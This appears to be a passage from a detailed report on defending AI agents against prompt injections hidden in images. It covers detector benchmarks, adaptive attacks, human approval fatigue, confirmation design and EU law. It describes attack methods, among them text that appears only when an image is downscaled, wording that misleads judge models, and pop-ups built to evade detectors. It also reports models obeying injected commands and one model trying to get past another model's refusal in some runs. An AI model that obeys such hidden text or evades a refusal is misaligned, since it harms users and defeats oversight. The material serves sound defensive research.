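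A developer can ask a vision-language model whether an image contains a malicious instruction. A model used this way, called a model judge, needs no special training. The table shows how often GPT-4o, the fine-tuned LLaVA and a combination of five image detectors flagged the images in WAInjectBench. The combination flagged an image if any of the five detectors did.

| Images | GPT-4o as judge | Fine-tuned LLaVA | Any of five detectors |
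|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups | 75% | 58% | 85% |
| Forum posts and issue reports | 93% | 57% | 100% |
| Planted form fields | 78% | 30% | 84% |
| Pop-ups, emails and messages from another attack | 94% | 11% | 95% |
| Imperceptibly altered product pictures | 3% | 9% | 29% |
| Screenshots containing those pictures | 0% | 8% | 12% |
| Imperceptibly altered whole pages | 0% | 6% | 13% |
| Harmless images | 0.2% | 9.3% | 13.8% |

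GPT-4o caught 75% of the pop-ups, while the best single text filter caught only about 1% of the text inside them. Extra wording in the pop-ups obscured the instruction, but their appearance made them recognizable.

GPT-4o almost never noticed the imperceptible changes. The combination flagged 12% or 13% of altered screenshots but 16.8% of harmless ones, so a flag on a screenshot was no evidence of this kind of attack. It did somewhat better on embedded pictures, flagging 29% of the altered ones and 4% of the harmless ones.

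#### Results on newer models

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, on a much larger collection in which most injections came from real websites. The collection contains 38,675 pairs of pages, and the pages in each pair differ only in whether the injection is present, so a detector trained on them can't succeed by learning that hostile pages tend to cover certain topics. The researchers trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, to judge each page correctly and to give the page with the injection a clearly higher score than the page without it.

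They then used screenshots to test it alongside four general models that had received only a prompt. Half of the test pages were hostile, so the detection rates below can be calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 93% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 34% |
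| GPT-5.4 nano | 25% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23% | 12% |

The general models in this test are small, and the larger models judged only the pages' HTML code. On that code, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of injections and wrongly flagged 14% of harmless pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught 80% and wrongly flagged 4%. The larger models might do worse on screenshots, as did all three small models tested on both.

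BrowseSafe-Guard's results are impressive, but its test pages came from the same collection as its training pages. The researchers also discarded pages if a model couldn't confirm that the injection appeared in the screenshot. The test therefore provides little evidence about text too faint for a model to read, and no evidence about perturbations.

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave larger models both the screenshot and the HTML. GPT-5.4 caught 92% of injections, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 97%. Their false-positive rates, calculated from the published accuracy, were about 5%, 7% and 17%. Some of the injections were only in the HTML, so these results don't measure image screening alone either.

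#### When the judge is misled

Text in an image can also mislead a model judge, as it apparently misled the supervisor models in the cancer study by Clusmann and colleagues. Cao and colleagues tested this by adding text to hostile pages to try to make the judge call them harmless. When the text was in the screenshot, the detection rate of one specialised judge, WebAgentGuard-4b, fell from 38% to 12% on a set of pop-ups. When the text was also in the HTML, the rate fell to 2.5%. The researchers' own detector, WARD, had been trained on examples of such text and still caught every attack.

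The judge may also receive a different version of the image from the one the working model receives. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent commercial models on 300 images with sharply outlined words laid over softly shaded ones. People could read both layers. At 512 by 512 pixels, the models mostly read the outlined words but almost never the full shaded text. At 64 by 64 pixels, they could read the shaded text but not the outlined words. If a judge receives the full-size image and the working model receives a much smaller copy, the judge may approve text that it never read. A detector should therefore examine the image as the working model receives it, and ideally the original too.

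Even so, asking a separate question about the image has some value, because a model working on a user's request can evidently follow text that it would recognise as an attack if asked. Across 15 models in BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues found that a model asked only to classify the page flagged the injection in 74% of the cases in which it followed that injection during a task. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5.

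### Comparing altered copies

Some detectors make several altered copies of an image and check whether a model responds to them consistently. The idea is that a computed perturbation is fragile, so a small change to the image may break it and produce a very different answer. JailGuard, for example, measures the disagreement between answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) ÷ Q(i))

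P and Q are probability distributions that represent the answers. Their divergence, D, is 0 if they are identical and grows as they become more different. JailGuard flags the image if D is too large.

In WAInjectBench, JailGuard caught 7% of the hostile images and flagged 5% of the harmless ones, so an alarm was very weak evidence that an image was hostile. In the tests by Du and colleagues, it flagged 28% of harmless images and only 8% of hostile ones. WAInjectBench used MiniGPT-4 to describe the altered copies of each image, and a newer model might do better because MiniGPT-4 is old and reads text poorly. But a large printed command stays readable after small alterations, and a model that obeys it in every copy will give consistent answers, which JailGuard treats as a sign that the image is harmless.

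#### ScaleGuard

ScaleGuard, which Zhao and colleagues published in November 2026, looks for one specific inconsistency, text that appears in an image only when software shrinks it. It compares the 512-pixel image with nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three resampling methods. If text consistently appears in the small copies but not in the large one, ScaleGuard rejects the image.

The researchers set ScaleGuard's thresholds on 30 hostile and 30 harmless images, then tested it on 70 of each. The attack succeeded on 43 of the 70 hostile images (61.4%) without ScaleGuard and on 17 (24.3%) with it. Success here means only that a model recovered the hidden words.

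They then gave the attacker access to the detector and one round to adapt. On 40 new images, ScaleGuard cut the number of successful attacks from 17 (42.5%) to 6 (15.0%). It rejected 11 of the 40 images (27.5%), compared with 28 of the 70 earlier ones (40%), so adapting helped the attacker evade it. But the adapted images also succeeded less often than the earlier ones when there was no defence. The changes that helped them evade the detector may have weakened the attack, although the two groups of images also used different prompts.

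ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the first test and none of the 40 in the second. Those 40 came from prompts already used in the first test. With no false alarms among 70 images, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 4%. A stricter definition of success gave a similar pattern, but the second test had so few successes that the reduction could have been due to chance.

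ScaleGuard cannot detect text that is visible at every image size, such as the line in the market photograph, because the model's readings of the resized copies all match. It also needs ten model readings per image, and the researchers do not report how long these take.

### Cleaning the image

A service can alter every image to try to destroy any hidden content, without deciding whether the image is hostile. Compression discards fine detail, resizing and blurring average neighbouring pixels, and random masking covers parts of the picture. This avoids rejecting harmless images but may damage them.

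Cleaning works best on content that depends on exact pixel values. JPEG compression, for instance, removed most of the effect of the perturbations that pushed MiniGPT-4 towards positive answers. Cleaning has much less effect on letters. Five kinds of cleaning, including area resampling, JPEG compression, blurring and random masking, left the success rate of Zhao and colleagues' attack within a percentage point of its original 68%.

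Removing the text itself is more effective. *Dyslexify* (2025), a study of misleading words in pictures, tested a method that finds text with OCR and heavily blurs it. This protected CLIP models better than the study's own defence, which changed the models internally. But the method has to run OCR on every image, and it can only remove text that the OCR detects.

Blurring all text also makes many ordinary requests impossible. A user might not need the writing in the market photograph for a summary, but would need it to find the prices. A service could blur only the text that a filter flags as suspicious, but the filter's misses and false positives would then be a problem again.

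### Ten hostile images in 100,000

Hostile images are far more common in test collections than in ordinary work. They make up more than two-thirds of the images in WAInjectBench. Suppose a company screens 100,000 images, 10 of them hostile, with a detector that catches 75% of hostile images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

It catches 7 or 8 of the 10 hostile images. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990, or about 1,000. Of the roughly 1,007 images that it flags, 0.7% are hostile. The general formula is

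share of flags that are hostile = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the prevalence, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. When hostile images are this rare, the result is close to p × d ÷ f. A flag makes an image about 75 times as likely to be hostile, but 75 times one in 10,000 is still less than 1%.

The next table applies the measured rates of several detectors to the same 100,000 images. Because the studies used different attacks, the table is more useful for showing the scale of the problem than for ranking the detectors.

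| Detector | Hostile images flagged, of 10 | Harmless images flagged | Share of flags that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, on pop-ups | 7.5 | 210 | 3.5% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, on screenshots | 9.3 | 6,080 | 0.15% |
| SnapGuard | 6.6 | 9,000 | 0.07% |
| Any of five detectors, in WAInjectBench | 5.0 | 13,800 | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on screenshots | 8.3 | 28,080 | 0.03% |

The false-positive rate matters more here than the detection rate. BrowseSafe-Guard would catch more hostile images than GPT-4o but give the company 29 times as many false alarms. GPT-4o's advantage is uncertain because its false-positive rate is based on just 2 mistakes in 948 images. It could plausibly produce from about 25 to 760 false alarms.

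Some evidence suggests that the same problem occurs in real use. To build BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues collected pages that a working browser agent had read. A classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them, and phrase searches supplied the rest. After removing duplicates, the researchers had three models vote on whether each page contained an injection. Only 5.3% of about 1.09 million pages passed the vote. Even if all of those pages had come from the classifier, at most about 11% of its flags would have been correct. Most of the flags were evidently false alarms, although the voting models may have missed some injections and were judging web text, not images.

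False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they look at many images during one task. If a detector has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, an agent that takes 20 screenshots has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰). Liu and colleagues similarly calculate that, on pages with several comments, a false-positive rate of 2.5% per comment becomes about 15.5% per page.

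Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their mistakes were unrelated. Two independent detectors with the rates in the example would both flag 5 or 6 of the 10 hostile images and only about 10 harmless ones. But real detectors often don't flag the same hostile images. When Liu and colleagues required a majority of their image detectors to flag an image, the false positives disappeared, but the detection rate fell to 1.2%.

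In the first example, the detector would cut the number of images to check by 99%, but a person reviewing the 1,007 flagged images would still face the low-prevalence effect. About 0.7% of those images would be hostile, slightly below the 1% prevalence at which people in the baggage experiment missed 30% of the tools. At the same miss rate, the reviewer would find about 5 of the original 10 hostile images.

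### Attackers who know the detector

Most of these detection rates come from fixed attacks, designed without the detector in mind. A real attacker can change the image and try again. If a detector catches 75% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 94%. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better. But this calculation only applies if the attacker can keep trying, and a service that blocks an account after the first alarm would allow far fewer attempts.

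*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends testing every defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Many fixed attacks use familiar phrases and formats, so a detector can score well against them just by recognising those.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues carried out such a test in November (*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, 2026). They built web pages with pop-ups that looked like ordinary sign-in notices, security checks or permission requests. Each button's harmful destination was in the page's code but not in the screenshot. The adaptive attacker had a description of the defence and could use feedback to revise each page up to ten times. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as downloading a file, before the defence raised an alarm.

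The table shows success rates for a browser agent, which receives screenshots and a list of page elements, and a computer-use agent, which receives only screenshots.

| Defence | Browser agent, fixed attack | Browser agent, adaptive attack | Computer-use agent, fixed attack | Computer-use agent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not tested | 92.0% | not tested |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
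| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| LLaVA as judge | 89.3% | 95.9% | 92.0% | 95.9% |

SnapGuard appeared strong on the fixed pages, but not once the attacker adapted to it. Nearly all of its alarms on those pages came from the smoothness check, so they depended on the general look of the page and very little on the request in the pop-up. Across all the defences in the study, the adaptive attack succeeded about 92% of the time.

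WARD's result differs from the others because it failed against the fixed attack as well. In May, Cao and colleagues had reported that it caught every injection in four outside collections and held up well against their own adaptive attacker. But the pop-ups in the November test contained no openly suspicious request, and WARD hardly ever flagged them.

Zhang and colleagues then trained WARD on their own attack pages. The fixed attack's success rate fell to zero, but the retrained detector also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups shown to the computer-use agent and 77% of those shown to the browser agent. The original detector had flagged about 1%. Hostile and harmless sign-in notices can look the same in a screenshot, so a detector that sees only the picture can't reliably tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the retrained detector would handle attacks newly adapted to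 it.

These attacks were visible pop-ups, and the main agent was a small open model, so the 92% doesn't carry over directly to hidden text or to the strongest commercial agents. The attacker could also query the defended system, which outsiders can't always do. But pages adapted to one agent usually worked unchanged on two others with the same defence, so an attacker may be able to practise on a different system instead.

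Other adaptive tests had similar results. The attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) got past every detector evaluated, even when several were used together. More attempts also help attackers against the models themselves. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget.

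Many real attackers don't seem to put in this much effort yet. When Chen and colleagues replayed injections from BrowseSafe++ unchanged against seven models, the injections succeeded on only 0.5% to 4% of tasks. With revisions over up to 64 attempts, the success rates rose to between 31% and 95%. A detector can therefore be worth running to stop crude attacks, as *The Attacker Moves Second* also concludes, even if a determined attacker could get past it.

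## Which checks must rest on models and which can rest on people

Software should do most of the work of inspecting images. Detectors miss many hidden instructions, and a determined attacker can get past most detectors, but people are in a worse position to inspect images. People are more useful later, when an agent is about to do something with serious consequences.

### The case for leaving pixels to software

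The argument has four premises:

1. A reviewer who looks at an image catches a hidden instruction only if it is shown, visible, noticed and recognised.
2. An attacker has to defeat only one of these four conditions.
3. AI systems take in more images than people can inspect.
4. Software can examine exactly what the model receives.

If all four are true, software has to do most of the pixel inspection. A detector can still do badly, even if it does better than a human reviewer.

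One objection to the first premise is that people can also stop an attack by noticing that the agent is about to do something odd. This is a good reason to have people check actions, but not pictures. Their checks help only if they see the action before it happens.

People also read some things better than models do, such as the camouflaged words in the CamHarmTI tests. But a model can't follow an instruction it can't read, so the difference matters mainly when a company screens images with a small, cheap model that reads less well than the main model. People who are good at spotting such words could help most by finding new kinds of hidden content that developers can test their detectors on.

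The second premise understates the attacker's difficulty, because the model also has to be able to read the text. Small or faint text mostly failed on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but it still worked well on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some ways of getting past a reviewer, such as Ghostcommit's use of an image the reviewer doesn't open, don't make the text any harder for a model to read.

Anthropic points out that every web page, embedded document and advertisement could carry malicious instructions. At 10 seconds per image, one person would need about seven working weeks to look through 100,000 images. A company could check a sample instead, but checking 1% of the images will catch at most about 1% of the hostile ones. If 10 in 100,000 are hostile, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none.

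This premise is weakest for a user with a single photograph, who has plenty of time to inspect it. The case for software then depends on the other premises, mainly that the user has no reason to study the margin.

The fourth premise is true only if the detector examines the same resized file that the model receives. Even then, the detector and the model may divide the pixels into patches differently, so they can interpret the same image differently.

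A detector that reads the image can also be vulnerable to what the image contains, as the failed supervisor test in oncology suggests, so it helps to have a second check elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two layers in some of its products: probes that detect injected instructions in incoming material, and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. A check on actions doesn't need the image. If it receives only the user's request and the proposed action, the text in the margin can't reach it directly, although the agent might copy some of that text into the action.

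### What people can judge

A user can decide whether to email their calendar to a stranger without sharp eyesight or technical training, because they know what they asked for and who they deal with, which software often has to guess.

People seem to review some decisions more carefully than others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Most single actions are harmless, so a low rejection rate is partly justified. Many of the rejected plans were probably safe too, and the user wanted a different approach, but people who reject that many plans are evidently reading them.

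The engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* similarly lets software approve the agent's actions in all his own coding, but checks each review himself when the agent reviews another person's code for him.

#### Approval fatigue

When an agent constantly asks for approval, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving and judge the consequences much less well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

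Anthropic measured the problem with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used the coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, and it blocked 89% of the same commands.

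The published counts also show how far the two overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught 6. Asking a person to approve every action is therefore a very weak backup for this classifier.

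These commands were in plain text on the testers' screens, so nothing was hidden. But the testers had none of their own files at risk, and developers working on their own projects might be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked, so the comparison is incomplete.

Data from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Frequent permission prompts may also lead people to switch them off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks.

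Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also worries more about prompt injection than about agents doing damage by accident, and the experiment with the testers did not involve injection.

### What to show people and when to ask them

Trail of Bits recommends a preview of the image as the model receives it. This deals with the first of the four conditions by putting the line on the reviewer's screen, but it doesn't make faint letters darker or draw attention to the margin.

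A product could do more by extracting the text from the image, listing it beside the picture in ordinary type, and drawing a box around each piece in the picture. Tiny or faint writing would then be easy to read. The market photograph might contain 40 pieces of text, mostly prices and shop signs, so the software should list anything that seems to address an AI model first. If it flagged harmless text, the user would only have to glance at it, whereas a detector that blocks images would have rejected the photograph.

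None of the studies described so far tested such a display on users. It would also show nothing for an adversarial perturbation or for text that the OCR missed, so a user might wrongly assume the picture was safe.

#### Confirmation before sensitive actions

Trail of Bits considers previews less important than designing the system so that a successful injection can do little harm. In particular, text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive tool call unless the user explicitly confirms it.

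A useful confirmation message would show the user what the agent is about to send, who will receive it, and which file the agent had just opened. The surrounding software, not the model, should write this message from the details of the action, because a model following an attacker's instructions could describe the action as harmless.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some evidence on confirmations. By default, OpenAI's agents have a policy on when to stop and ask, for example before making certain purchases. OpenAI tested its models with and without this policy in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous instructions and complex permissions made mistakes likely. The table shows how often each kind of bad outcome occurred.

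| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped the older model a lot, especially with transactions. It did much less for Astra, which was already more careful, and did not reduce Astra's data leaks. An agent may ask before buying something but fail to realise that a routine step will expose private information.

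These tests did not involve prompt injection or measure how well real users answer an agent's questions. The policy is also only an instruction to the model, and an injected command could make the model ignore it. To defend against hidden instructions, the software around the model has to enforce the pause.

#### Limits on what an image can trigger

The simplest limit is to withhold tools that a task doesn't need, such as access to email when the task is to summarise a photograph.

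Chaikin and Sahib, of the browser company Brave, recommend similar limits for browsers. An AI assistant in a browser acts with the user's logged-in access, so text on one web page can lead it to the user's bank or email. Browsers' same-origin policy normally keeps websites away from each other's data, but it doesn't help if the assistant itself moves between them. Chaikin and Sahib therefore want browsers to separate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, and to let the assistant open websites or read emails only when the user explicitly asks.

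Some agents, such as one that reads photographed invoices and pays them, need both outside images and powerful tools. Their limits have to depend on the action. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier also checks where an upload is going, because an upload that is routine when sent to a team's private storage can be a leak on a public site.

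Limits also have to hold when the agent tries to get around them. In one of OpenAI's tests, after a second model had just refused to allow an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by attempting something similar, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

For the five kinds of reviewer, the work might be divided like this:

| Reviewer | Work for software | Work for the person |
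|---|---|---|
| User | Reading all the text in an upload | Deciding whether to send, buy or delete something |
| Clinician | Finding text that doesn't belong on a scan | Deciding whether the draft finding fits the scan and the patient |
| Code reviewer | Opening and transcribing every image in a proposed change | Deciding whether the project needs the image and whether agents should follow it |
| Person watching an agent | Blocking actions outside the task | Approving the plan and a few high-stakes actions |
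| Auditor | Storing the model's exact input and searching all of it | Judging flagged images and tracing the cause of a failure |

A confirmation step is least able to protect the clinician's part, because the harm is a wrong finding and there may be no suspicious action to stop. As one precaution, the clinician can read the scan before seeing the model's draft.

### Injection rates reported by the laboratories

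The need for these precautions depends on how often injections succeed against current agents. Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company that runs competitions where people attack AI agents. The attacks hide instructions in material that an agent reads while coding, using tools or operating a computer.

| Source | Attacks in the set | Model | Success within 15 attempts |
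|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 1,130 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 1,130 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 1,810 | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 1,810 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The 2.0% and the 8.5% can't be compared directly because the two companies used different sets of attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on OpenAI's. Anthropic also tested its own model without extra safeguards, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. Both companies have since released newer models.

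Defenses have improved quickly. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By July, according to The Decoder, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. The tests were different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, and zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

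In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, three Claude models in auto mode each resisted all 720 injection attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's equivalent protection, followed the injection in 5.83% of attempts. But even without auto mode, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test gives little evidence of how much auto mode's classifier adds.

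A low average success rate can hide scenarios that are vulnerable to attack. When an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, only 0.56% of all attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. With the probes on, 0.18% of attempts succeeded, and the number of scenarios with at least one success fell to 4. The attacker had practised on the same scenarios. Anthropic describes this as deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know the target system and they risk detection with each attempt.

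TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. They also mix text and screenshot attacks, and none is specific to small or faint writing in a picture.

Anthropic and OpenAI have left users a smaller but more important role. Auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it was extending the mode to most Claude apps. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that run a live service). OpenAI's default policy leaves certain purchases and messages to the user. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may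 never be fully solved.

### What EU law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems that rank job applicants and many that form part of medical devices. A chatbot that summarises a user's photographs would not normally count as high-risk.

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

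- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies in how it works
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Inspecting inputs could help with the first item, since a command in the margin of a scan is an anomaly. But it can't satisfy the article by itself, because a radiologist who checked every scan for hidden text but couldn't overrule the model's finding would lack the powers in the last two items. Oversight would also be hard to call effective if it depended on people noticing text that their screens don't show or that human eyes can't make out.

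The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a watch list. In general, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. They can do this by comparing the faces, but if both work from the same altered image, they may make the same mistake.

Article 15 deals with hostile inputs more directly, requiring high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes technical measures against inputs designed to make a model err. A provider that relied on human overseers to spot hidden instructions would therefore probably not comply with Article 15, even if its arrangements for overriding and stopping the system satisfied Article 14.
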